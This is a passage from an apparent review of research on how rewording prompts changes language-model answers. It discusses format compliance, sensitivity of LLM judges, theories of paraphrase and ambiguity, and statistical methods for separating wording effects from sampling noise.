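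Some of these flips have causes other than wording. Gemma-2 probably guessed at many of the graduate-level questions in GPQA, and a small change in the prompt can easily alter a guess. In MATH, the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the template. Annotators agreed least on NarrativeQA, so some flips there may come from inconsistent annotation. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding to exclude variation between runs of the same prompt, but it doesn't eliminate that variation completely.

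Average accuracy seems to hold steady in some newer models too. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro on legal multiple-choice questions varied by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points across five phrasings of the instruction. But *ReliableEval* (2025) reports substantial sensitivity to prompts in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time.

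### When the requested format disappears

Hua and colleagues designed their judge to ignore differences in form. A model was not penalized for writing only "B" when the template asked for "I have chosen option B". Other researchers have studied such lapses as a separate problem.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 queries, each in its original wording and five rewordings. Some of the originals asked for a bare label or a single choice. After rewording, the models often replied in conversational prose instead, and programs that looked for an exact match misjudged the replies. Liu and Meng used a more lenient test that accepted the right label as a whole word anywhere in the reply, but only about 22 percent of the replies to the reworded label and choice prompts passed.

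A human reader might accept more of these answers, since prose can express an answer without using the label. For example, "The reviewer loved it" means that the review is positive. A reply in prose is reasonable if the reworded prompt no longer asked for a bare label, but if it still did, the model failed to follow an instruction.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and give the category, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases copied from the text. Each model did this three times under the original instruction and three times under each of three rewordings, which were meant to keep every format requirement. The table shows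 the two models whose category and format results diverged most clearly.

| Model | Instruction | Contained readable JSON | Met every requirement | Same category as under the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 98.6% | 50.3% | |
| | Rewording 1 | 31.2% | 0.7% | 94.1% |
| | Rewording 2 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 95.4% |
| | Rewording 3 | 30.9% | 8.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 94.7% | 51.0% | |
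| | Rewording 1 | 14.8% | 8.8% | 82.7% |
| | Rewording 2 | 27.8% | 15.2% | 91.9% |
| | Rewording 3 | 96.0% | 44.7% | 93.9% |

Chance doesn't explain these drops, since Qwen2.5 produced readable JSON in all three runs of the original instruction for 98.4 percent of the items. Rewording had little effect on some models. Mistral-7B, for example, met every requirement in 41 to 44 percent of cases whichever instruction it received. Olmo-3-7B was inconsistent even when the prompt stayed the same, giving the same category in all three runs for only 34 percent of the items.

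In one example, Qwen2.5 labelled a text about golf's Ryder Cup "Sports" under both the original instruction and the first rewording. But under the rewording it left out the square brackets that JSON requires around a list, so a program could not read the output.

The original prompt and the second rewording both call the key phrases "a list" and ask for "valid" JSON. The first and third rewordings use neither word, which may be why Qwen2.5 had trouble with them. JSON requires the brackets anyway, so the task had not strictly changed, but these two prompts were less explicit about them. This explanation doesn't work for Llama-3, which did badly under the second rewording and well under the third.

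Whether a lost format is a scoring artifact or a failure of the model depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether Qwen2.5 can tell sports news from business news, the drop in the score is an artifact. The scorer rejected 99 percent of the model's output over missing brackets and similar faults, but the model chose the same category as before in 94 percent of cases.

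But the format was also part of the instruction. If another program has to use the output, a missing bracket can stop that program from working even when the category is right. Maiti and Chowdhury stress this for systems in which a model calls software tools or extracts data. In such systems, an answer in the wrong format is a failure, and a judge that overlooks the format would hide it.

A single low score can combine the two. *Augur* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned to advise on product decisions, that scored 0 percent on 11 cases under a generic prompt and 73 percent under the prompt used in the finished application. Under the generic prompt, it named actions outside the five it could choose from. The researchers treat that result as a test of format compliance and not of the model's judgement. They also trace it to fine-tuning, which had tied the model's output format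 closely to the application's prompt, so the model did have a real weakness. (The two prompts differed in more than wording.)

If a model drops the requested format after a prompt is reworded but still chooses the same category, this is little evidence that it follows wording rather than meaning. It does show that wording can affect how fully a model carries out an instruction it otherwise follows.

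### Whether model judges depend on wording too

If a model does the scoring, the wording of its instructions could affect the scores. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) raises this point in reply to Hua and colleagues. The researchers had 25 models judge the same items under two wordings of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also repeated identical prompts, and subtracted each model's agreement with itself on the repeated prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

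Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Merging the coherence ratings into "high" and "low" reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so much of it came from the five-point scale. The researchers regarded a loss of less than 2 points as unimportant. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, they could show a loss larger than that only for coherence and the truth of statements.

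Hua and colleagues criticised the strict reading of verdicts, yet Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their own strict reading protects them from this criticism. Strict reading can't explain the result for coherence, though, because fewer than 1 percent of any judge's verdicts were unreadable. It is harder to rule out that rewording changed what some instructions meant. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so that a consistent judge appeared to contradict itself. They checked the new instructions for that fault, but had no independent reader confirm that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgement.

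These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' case only slightly. Their judge compared each answer with a reference answer. None of the four tasks involves this comparison, which leaves less room for interpretation. They also used the same judging instruction for all 12 templates in each benchmark, so rewording it might have raised or lowered all 12 scores but probably would not have changed the spread between them much.

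A judge that accepted wrong answers would be a more serious problem, because it could make a model look steadier than it was. It is reassuring that the judge mostly agreed with the human annotators. Agreement beyond chance was 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The choice of judge did matter in one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was 0.020 when the model judged its own answers but 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

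The wording of judging instructions matters more when researchers compare scores from studies that used different instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on only 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10, even when the researchers took the majority of 20 runs, though ten questions is a very small sample. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that the share of omissions a judge detected in written reasoning varied by 59 percentage points between judging prompts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a fully reworded judging prompt as a new measuring instrument that researchers should test separately.

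Researchers can score some tasks without text matching or a judge. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues' warning about rigid scoring and describes an experiment in which models turn written theories into programs. The researchers run each program on a fixed set of numbers and compare the results. This avoids disputes over how a model phrased its answer, but it only works when a computer can run the output.

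## The view that rewording changes the question

Hua and colleagues treat many changed answers as the same answer in another form. A changed answer may also be correct because the rewording slightly changed the question. Two phrasings rarely ask for exactly the same thing, and a researcher who marks the new answer against the old answer key will record an error even when the model answered the new question correctly.

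The argument rests on two claims. The first is that rewording a question nearly always changes its meaning, a view some philosophers and linguists have defended for decades. The second is that the change in meaning is large enough to affect the right answer, which depends on the question and is much harder to establish.

### Whether two expressions can mean the same

In "On Likeness of Meaning" (1949), the philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded that no two different expressions have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) reconstructs his argument. Goodman wanted to explain meaning without abstract objects, so he started from a term's extension, the things it applies to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" have the same extension, since both apply to nothing, yet they differ in meaning. But the compounds "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" apply to different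 pictures. Goodman called a term's own extension primary and the extensions of its compounds secondary, and he proposed that two terms mean the same only if they agree in both.

No two terms can meet this standard. For example, the phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is contradictory, but it is still a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. Since only one of these compounds applies to the phrase, "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in meaning. A similar phrase can be constructed for any pair of terms. Goodman accepted this result and treated sameness of meaning as a matter of degree. Terms that only such contrived compounds can distinguish are more alike in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur".

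*A reconception of meaning*, a reply to Goodman, argues that his proof fails because it in effect allows a test he had rejected. The test compares words by putting them inside quotation marks, where any two words differ.

Even a sound proof that every pair of wordings differs in meaning would not help the view much, because it couldn't explain why a model changes its answer for some pairs and not for others. The idea that sameness of meaning comes in degrees is more useful. Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, discuss sentences that play the same role in a person's thinking, and they warn that too fine a standard would make the notion trivial. They also suggest that A may match B in this way, and B may match C, without A matching C. If so, two rewordings that each match the original may not match each other, which matters for studies that check each wording only against the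 original and then compare all pairs.

Keeping the truth conditions the same, as the instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* require, is not enough either. *Saying the Same Thing* (2026) points out that sentences can be true in the same possible situations and still say different things. "Seven is prime" and "Eight is even" are both true in every situation, but nobody would accept one as a rewording of the other.

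### What linguists accept as a rewording

Linguists usually don't require a rewording to keep exactly the same meaning. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) count two sentences as rewordings of each other if they convey approximately the same meaning in different words. By this standard, "the school's buses seat 40 students" and "the school's buses cram in 40 students" are rewordings of each other, although "cram in" sounds like a complaint.

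Bhagat and Hovy list 25 kinds of change that produce such sentences. For most kinds, they made ten example pairs and had two annotators judge whether each pair was a rewording. The annotators accepted 95 percent of synonym swaps, 85 percent of switches between active and passive, and 70 percent of changes of tense. They accepted only 30 percent of swaps between a device and the person who operates it, such as "The plane took off" for "The pilot took off". These figures are rough because each is based on 20 judgements.

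A paraphrase that is close enough for a statement may be too loose for a question. The annotators accepted 95 percent of paraphrases that substituted an approximate number, and Bhagat and Hovy's example replaces "at least 23" dead soldiers with "about 25". If forty soldiers died, the answer to whether at least 23 died is yes, but the answer to whether about 25 died is no. The table shows this shift and three others that rewording can introduce.

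| What shifts | One wording | Another wording | When the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | Does the patient believe that the drug is unsafe? | Does the patient know that the drug is unsafe? | The drug is safe, but the patient thinks it isn't |
| Scope | Are there many schools that have not banned the novel? | Is it false that many schools have banned the novel? | Many schools have banned it and many have not |
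| Emphasis | Did the nurse administer the drug? | Was it the nurse who administered the drug? | The nurse gave one dose and a doctor gave the other |
| Precision | Did at least 23 soldiers die? | Did about 25 soldiers die? | Forty soldiers died |

The two wordings in each pair have the same answer in most situations, so a checker who imagines an ordinary case will accept them as equivalent. But a model given an unusual case may be right to answer them differently.

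### What an unusual phrasing suggests

A wording can also suggest more than it literally says. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people assume the other speaker is cooperating, and look for a reason when that speaker seems to break a rule. The teaching handout *Grice's System* lists his four rules about manner as avoiding obscurity, avoiding ambiguity, being brief and being orderly. "She caused the car to stop" is longer than "She stopped the car", so a listener may infer that she did something other than press the brake. Similarly, "Which city currently serves as the capital of France?" may suggest that the capital has moved.

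Rewordings made for tests are often longer or odder than what people normally write. Nothing in the prompt shows that a researcher wanted variety, so a model that has learned how people use language may treat an odd phrasing as a hint about the meaning.

But a hint in the wording mostly affects what else belongs in the answer, such as a remark about the capital's history, and doesn't change the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Odd phrasing also doesn't reliably give a hint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that Grice's rules of conversation often conflict. Someone may write at length, for example, only to be exact.

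### Search questions with several answers

Many questions are ambiguous before anyone rewords them. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from NQ-Open, a test that treats each question as having a single answer. Crowd workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. If they found more than one, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each one, so that only that answer fitted. For the development and test questions, two workers did this independently and a third reviewed their work.

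The workers found several answers for 51 percent of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions. One question was when the first Harry Potter film came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A researcher might reword the question as "When was the film first shown?", which favours the earlier date, or "When was the film released?", which favours the later one. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common problem was that the event was unclear (39 percent). For example, a wedding in *Grey's Anatomy* could be the informal or the legal one. In other questions, it was unclear which person was meant or whether a bonus episode counted.

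These figures depend on how one counts. For a question such as when the new season of a series comes out, workers could list up to three past events, which can turn one missing date into three answers. *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) reports that 879 of 1,000 random questions from the training part of the collection had one answer, while Min and colleagues give 53 percent for the same part. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two studies must have counted or sampled differently. The workers also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, two workers' lists of answers scored 60.8 against each other, though a sample of reviewed lists scored 89.0 against the researchers' own.

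Readers often can't see this kind of ambiguity from the question alone. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes it from ambiguity that is visible in the wording. "Who won?" is clearly incomplete, and a system can only ask for more detail. The Harry Potter question looks complete, and only someone who knows about the premiere can offer the two dates as alternatives.

The systems of 2020 handled these questions badly. A classifier trained to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones was right 67 percent of the time, while always giving the more common label would have scored 60 percent. The best system scored 35.9 out of 100 for finding the right set of answers. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the errors are relevant to rewording. Among 20 questions for which the system found some of the answers, it gave a single answer to 15, and for 11 of those the researchers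 saw no good reason to prefer that answer to the others. A small change of wording could easily change which of several equally good answers a system gives. Min and colleagues did not test this, but a benchmark that accepted only one date for the film would count such a change as a flip.

### Sentences with several readings

Min and colleagues' questions are mostly unclear about the facts they refer to. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs that covers ambiguity in the language itself. The task is to say whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Liu and colleagues count a pair as ambiguous if different readings lead to different answers. For example, "John and Anna are married" means they are a couple if they are married to each other, but the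 sentence also fits two people with other spouses.

Liu and colleagues wrote or collected 142 of the pairs, and a language model generated the rest. Two linguistics students independently labelled each generated pair and wrote out the readings, and the researchers merged the students' work. The share of ambiguous pairs was 35.2 percent, but this can't be used to estimate how common ambiguity is in ordinary text, because the researchers selected pairs that were likely to be ambiguous.

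The researchers then showed ambiguous pairs to nine crowd workers each. When the workers had to choose one label, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.12. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentence with one that spelled out a single reading, agreement rose to 0.67. Workers who gave different answers had mostly read the sentence differently, and they could see the other reading when someone pointed it out.

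A rewording of an ambiguous sentence must either keep the ambiguity or settle on one reading. Liu and colleagues used this to look for misleading political claims. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, reworded each of 200 claims five times, and a second model flagged a claim if it gave more than one label to the claim paired with any of its rewordings. One claim was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must serve before they can apply for parole. InstructGPT reworded this as Rhode Island being among the states where they must serve longest. A researcher who used that rewording in a test would have reversed the claim's most natural reading.

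The method flagged 88.8 percent of the claims whose fact-checkers had mentioned an ambiguity. These made up only 12.4 percent of all the claims it flagged, although some of the others were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers had not mentioned.

If models changed their answers because they detected such differences, they should be good at telling readings apart, but in 2023 they were not. When GPT-4 had to write out the readings of ambiguous sentences, crowd workers accepted its answers for 32 percent of 50 examples, compared with 89.7 percent for the readings in the collection. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76 percent of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, that it could mean only the first, and that it could mean only the second.

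A model may still be sensitive to a reading that it can't describe. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing how well models predicted continuations of each reading with how well they predicted continuations of a sentence with one noun changed. Flan-T5, which failed completely at writing out readings, favoured all the true readings over the changed sentence in 81 percent of cases, compared with about 33 percent expected from guessing. They could not test GPT-4 this way because OpenAI did not release the necessary probabilities. The models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model's explanations are a poor guide to which readings affect its answers.

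### How often machine rewordings go wrong

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) checked machine rewordings by hand. They had two models reword 120 short scenes from BBQ, a set of questions that tests models for stereotypes. Each rewording either replaced prepositions or put the scene into African American English. The table leaves out texts that the models returned unchanged.

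| Change | Model | Texts changed | Correct | Faults of meaning | Unnatural phrasing | Wrong kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 82.5% | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| | GPT-4o | 115 | 88.7% | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Dialect | DeepSeek-V3 | 112 | 83.0% | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| | GPT-4o | 94 | 85.1% | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The annotators rejected 63 of the 418 texts, but only 7 for a change of meaning, which is under 2 percent of all the texts. The listed faults add up to only 54, so the number with a changed meaning may be slightly higher. In one of these, "the family with young kids" became "the family for young kids". A more common fault was awkward English, such as "giving advice toward" two people. Awkwardness doesn't change the question, although on Grice's account it might still affect how a reader interprets it.

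Automatic checks missed many of these faults. The rules that Chataigner and colleagues wrote for preposition changes accepted 10 of the 17 faulty texts from DeepSeek-V3 and 6 of the 13 from GPT-4o. Similarity measures helped little, because changing one preposition leaves a text nearly identical to the original whether or not its meaning changes.

Changing only prepositions leaves little room for the meaning to change. Readers find more faults when models rewrite freely. Mizrahi and colleagues' annotator, for example, rejected at least about 10 percent of the reworded instructions. Translation can be much less faithful. Liu and colleagues translated their ambiguous sentences into Yorùbá and back, choosing Yorùbá because they wanted versions that were close but often unfaithful. Crowd workers accepted the result as a possible reading only 46.7 percent of the time, so this figure doesn't show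 how faithful careful rewording is.

Some faults recur across these studies. A rewriter replaces a word with a related one, such as "auscultation" with "stethoscope", or changes a small word that expresses a relation, such as "on" to "in". It also leaves out details that the answer depends on, or keeps only one meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

### Questions with one answer

The view is weakest for arithmetic and for facts that have one answer, because two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. Some of the flips described earlier are of this kind. Spelling "color" as "colour" doesn't change a question's meaning, and 1963 is the wrong year for *Doctor Who* in HDTV however the question is read.

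Large totals are less decisive than these single cases. Take Phi-4's drop from 93.4 percent accuracy to 38.2 percent strict accuracy over about twenty rewordings per problem. Suppose that the model was perfectly steady, and failed only when a rewording had changed the problem. If about 4.4 percent of the rewordings had done so, at random, that alone would explain the fall:

$$0.934 \times (1-0.044)^{20} \approx 0.38$$

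This assumption is extreme, since a changed problem can keep its answer, and Thakur and colleagues checked for that. But a fault rate of 4 or 5 percent is not unusual for machine rewordings, so Phi-4's low strict accuracy can't refute the view, even though the problems are arithmetic.

Faghih and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. For up to 23 percent of questions, the original wording led to a different verdict from the majority of wordings, and a few faulty rewordings scattered at random would rarely change a majority. Also, if a rewording alters the question while the answer key stays the same, right answers should become wrong much more often than wrong ones become right. Yet average accuracy usually changed little, so gains must have offset many of the losses. A rewording can improve accuracy by clarifying an unclear question, but there is little to clarify in an ordinary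 sum.

Even on this view, the model made a mistake under at least one wording of questions like these. A slight difference in emphasis or tone excuses the mistake only if it affects the correct answer. The view is stronger for open search questions and for questions of opinion, where people's survey answers also shift with the wording. For questions between these cases, researchers need tests that distinguish unclear questions from inconsistent models. A quick reading can't show that a factual question has only one answer, since Min and colleagues' workers often had to search several Wikipedia pages to find a second.

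## Rewording compared with asking again

When Faghih and colleagues reworded questions, gains in accuracy on some questions offset most of the losses on others. A model that is uncertain of its answers would produce the same pattern. If two answers are almost equally likely, nearly any change to the prompt can switch the model from one to the other, and running the identical prompt again may do the same. On this account, a changed answer reflects the model's uncertainty rather than any special effect of the new wording.

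### What chance alone would produce

Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, whatever the wording. It should get about 80 right the first time. Under a second wording, it should get about 16 of those 80 wrong and about 16 of the other 20 right. Accuracy stays at about 80 percent, but about 32 items switch between right and wrong. Asking again in the original wording should produce just as many switches. For an item with a chance p of being right, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5.

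Chance alone also lowers strict accuracy as researchers add wordings. By the formula given earlier, a model with a 0.95 chance of answering an item correctly under each wording gets it right under all of six independent wordings about 74 percent of the time, and under all of twenty about 36 percent of the time. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different strict accuracies just because one used more wordings.

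Phi-4's results on GSM8K are close to what chance variation in its answers would produce. If the model had a 0.953 chance of solving each problem under any wording, its strict accuracy over twenty wordings would be 38 percent, which matches Thakur and colleagues' figure. As calculated earlier, a fault rate of 4.4 percent in the rewordings would also give 38 percent, so strict accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model's answers vary by chance or some of the rewordings are faulty.

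Real models are more sure of some answers than of others. On a 100-item test, a model that always gets the same 95 items right and always misses the other five has the same average accuracy as one with a 0.95 chance of getting each item right. But over six wordings, the first model's strict accuracy (the share of items it gets right every time) stays at 95 percent, while the second's falls to about 74 percent.

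### Why greedy decoding hides uncertainty

Many of these studies used greedy decoding, so rerunning the same prompt rarely changes the answer. Chance may still play a part, because greedy decoding shows only which answer is most probable, not how much more probable it is than the others.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 51 percent and answer B 49 percent. Greedy decoding returns A on every run. If a rewording shifts the probabilities to 49 and 51 percent, greedy decoding returns B on every run. The researcher records that rewording the prompt changed the answer and repeating it did not, although the two answers were almost equally likely under both wordings.

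Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that greedy decoding hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0, where temperature is the setting that controls how freely a model picks less probable tokens. If the model reasons at length before answering, an early token can also commit it to one line of reasoning that doesn't reflect the other answers it might have reached.

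In the example, the rewording caused the flip, but an extra space might have caused it too. Researchers therefore need to know whether rewording a prompt changes the answer more than sampling the same prompt again does, and more than an edit unrelated to the question does.

### Splitting the variation

Repeated sampling makes it possible to separate the sources of variation. Messing borrows a method that psychologists developed for measurements that depend on several things at once, such as the rater and the occasion. In a simplified form, for one model at one temperature, the result of run r on item i under wording v is

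$$Y_{ivr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + \rho_{ivr}$$

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ is the overall average. The other terms are:

- α, the item part. Some items are harder than others under every wording.
- φ, the wording part. Some wordings raise or lower accuracy across the whole test.
- αφ, the item-by-wording part. A wording makes one item easier and another harder.
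- ρ, the repeat part. Runs of the identical prompt differ.

The method treats the parts as independent, so their variances add up to the total. If researchers reword each item separately, no wording is common to all the items, so they can't separate the wording part from the item-by-wording part.

Two imaginary models show why the repeats matter. The first has a 0.8 chance of being right on every item under every wording. The second always answers a given item correctly under four-fifths of the wordings and incorrectly under the rest, and the wordings that fail differ from item to item. With one run per wording, both models have an accuracy of 80 percent and a flip rate of 32 percent. But all of the first model's variance (0.16) belongs to the repeat part, and all of the second model's belongs to the item-by-wording part. Only a second run of the same prompts would reveal this difference.

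Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran each condition once. They divided the variance into a part due to the test items and a remainder, which they attributed to changes in the prompt. The remainder was about half of the total for most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They describe it as an upper bound on the prompt's effect, because a single run can't separate that effect from chance. The bound could be very loose. For the first imaginary model, this method would attribute all of the variance to the prompt, even though wording has no effect.

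Most of their changes are also typing errors, extra spaces and similar edits rather than rewordings. Rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Chance doesn't readily explain GPT-5's drop, since it should raise accuracy as often as it lowers it. But the GPT-5 figure is somewhat inflated because it is based on the worst of three kinds of rewording on each benchmark.

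How much of the variation comes from repeating the same prompt depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times. The table shows how the variance divided.

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
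|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the remainder reflects prompts that suited some models better than others. A researcher who ran each prompt once and counted the ideas could easily mistake variation between runs of the same prompt for an effect of the prompt. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, and only one was a plain change of phrasing, so the 36.4 percent for originality does not estimate the effect of rewording.

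### Why a steady average says little about single answers

Messing also applied the full method to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The experiment used 200 questions, four wordings of the instruction, three models and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across the wordings. The parts of the uncertainty in the average score that involve wording made up only 2.7 percent of the total.

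This result concerns the average and leaves room for many flips. With N items, V wordings and R runs, the simplified model gives the variance of the average as

$$\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{NVR}$$

For 200 items and four wordings, the formula divides the item-by-wording variance by 800, so changes in the answers to individual items hardly affect the average. In a separate analysis of safety ratings, Messing found that variation between repeated runs was large for individual items but accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the uncertainty in the average.

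The MMLU result also depends on which wordings are included. A fifth version of the instruction left out the request to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded this version because it changed the answer format. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the uncertainty due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent, so one badly formed instruction can account for most of the uncertainty.

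### Three runs of a search system

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a model decides whether to look up documents before it answers. The researchers ran the whole test three times at a temperature of 0.7. In one system built on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions that require several facts averaged 41.0 percent for the original wordings and 23.8 percent for versions rewritten by volunteers, with standard deviations across runs of 1.4 and 0.2 points. On the SQuAD questions, accuracy fell from 28.8 to 17.2 percent, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 points.

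Random variation between runs can't explain gaps this large. But not every comparison showed such a gap. With another method of deciding when to search, the same model scored 23.6 percent on the original wordings of a third set of questions and 23.0 percent on the rewritten ones, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

The deviations make the comparison look more exact than it is, because they measure only the variation between reruns, not the variation from the choice of questions. The volunteers rewrote 100 questions from each set, and an accuracy of 24 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. The drop of 17 points is still much larger than that. The volunteers' versions were also much shorter than the originals, so missing detail may explain some of the drop.

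The three runs don't show how consistent the individual answers were, because accuracy can stay almost the same from run to run while many answers change.

Jang and colleagues counted how often rewording a question flipped the model's decision whether to search. On SQuAD, the rate was 44.6 percent at temperature 0 and between 42.7 and 45.5 percent at three higher temperatures. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause. That must be right at temperature 0, but a model that is close to undecided would also produce high rates at every temperature. Each question had two rewritten versions. If a flip in either counts, a model that makes its usual decision 82 percent of the time, regardless of wording, would have a flip rate of about 45 percent. Repeating the original question at the same temperatures and counting the flips would have shown how much of the rate was chance.

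### Adding text that means nothing

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt shows how much answers change even when the question itself stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of words made from random letters in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten random texts.

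For each question, the researchers took the difference between the two shares of right answers, Δ_i. They defined instability as the average size of this difference, ignoring its direction:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

Chance alone makes this number positive, because differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. For a question with a 0.5 chance of a right answer, two sets of 20 runs differ by about 13 points on average even if the added text does nothing. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly simulated results for both conditions from the runs without added text. They then subtracted the average instability in these simulations from the measured value. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

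| Model | Test | Change in average accuracy | Measured instability | Expected from chance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | MMLU-Pro | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 |

Chance accounts for nearly half of GPT-5.5's measured instability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about four-fifths of gpt-oss-120b's on GPQA. For Mistral-Large-3, it accounts for less than a fifth. Without the repeats, a researcher would have attributed all the instability to the added text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is only a rough correction, because real and random changes don't simply add up when their direction is ignored.

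Splitting the runs in half gives better evidence that the changes were not due to chance alone. The changes for each question in one half correlated with those in the other, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.62 on GPQA. If the changes were random, the correlation would be near zero. Meaningless text therefore consistently made particular questions harder or easier for a model.

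Those questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, and the measurements were reliable enough to have detected a modest correlation. This is evidence against the idea that some questions are inherently sensitive to rewording, whichever model answers them. Three models also rated the questions for ambiguity, and their ratings were unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's accuracy on the questions changed.

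GPT-5.4 changed more on questions where it was already uncertain, meaning that it sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong without the added text. The correlation seemed strong at first, at 0.66, but the researchers had used the same runs to measure both uncertainty and change, so chance variation in those runs affected both measures. With separate runs, the correlation fell to 0.21. Limited data probably lowered that figure, since even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertainty was almost no help in predicting whether accuracy would rise or fall.

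These results support part of the chance account. They rule out variation between runs as the whole explanation, but they also show that an answer can change reproducibly without any rewording. Ten tokens of invented words were enough to produce some instability. A researcher who finds more flips under rewording than under repetition would still need to check whether any other change to the prompt would have had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues did not reword the questions, so their figures don't show how the effect of rewording compares with that of invented words.

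Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned first, its chance-corrected instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Results from models that answer immediately may therefore overstate how unstable the same models are when they reason.

### What would show an effect of wording

The simplest test is to run each wording at least twice, with sampling switched on, and compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeats. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances of a right answer to one item under two wordings. Runs under different wordings disagree with probability s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁). Repeats of one wording disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), and averaging this over the two wordings and subtracting it leaves

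$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

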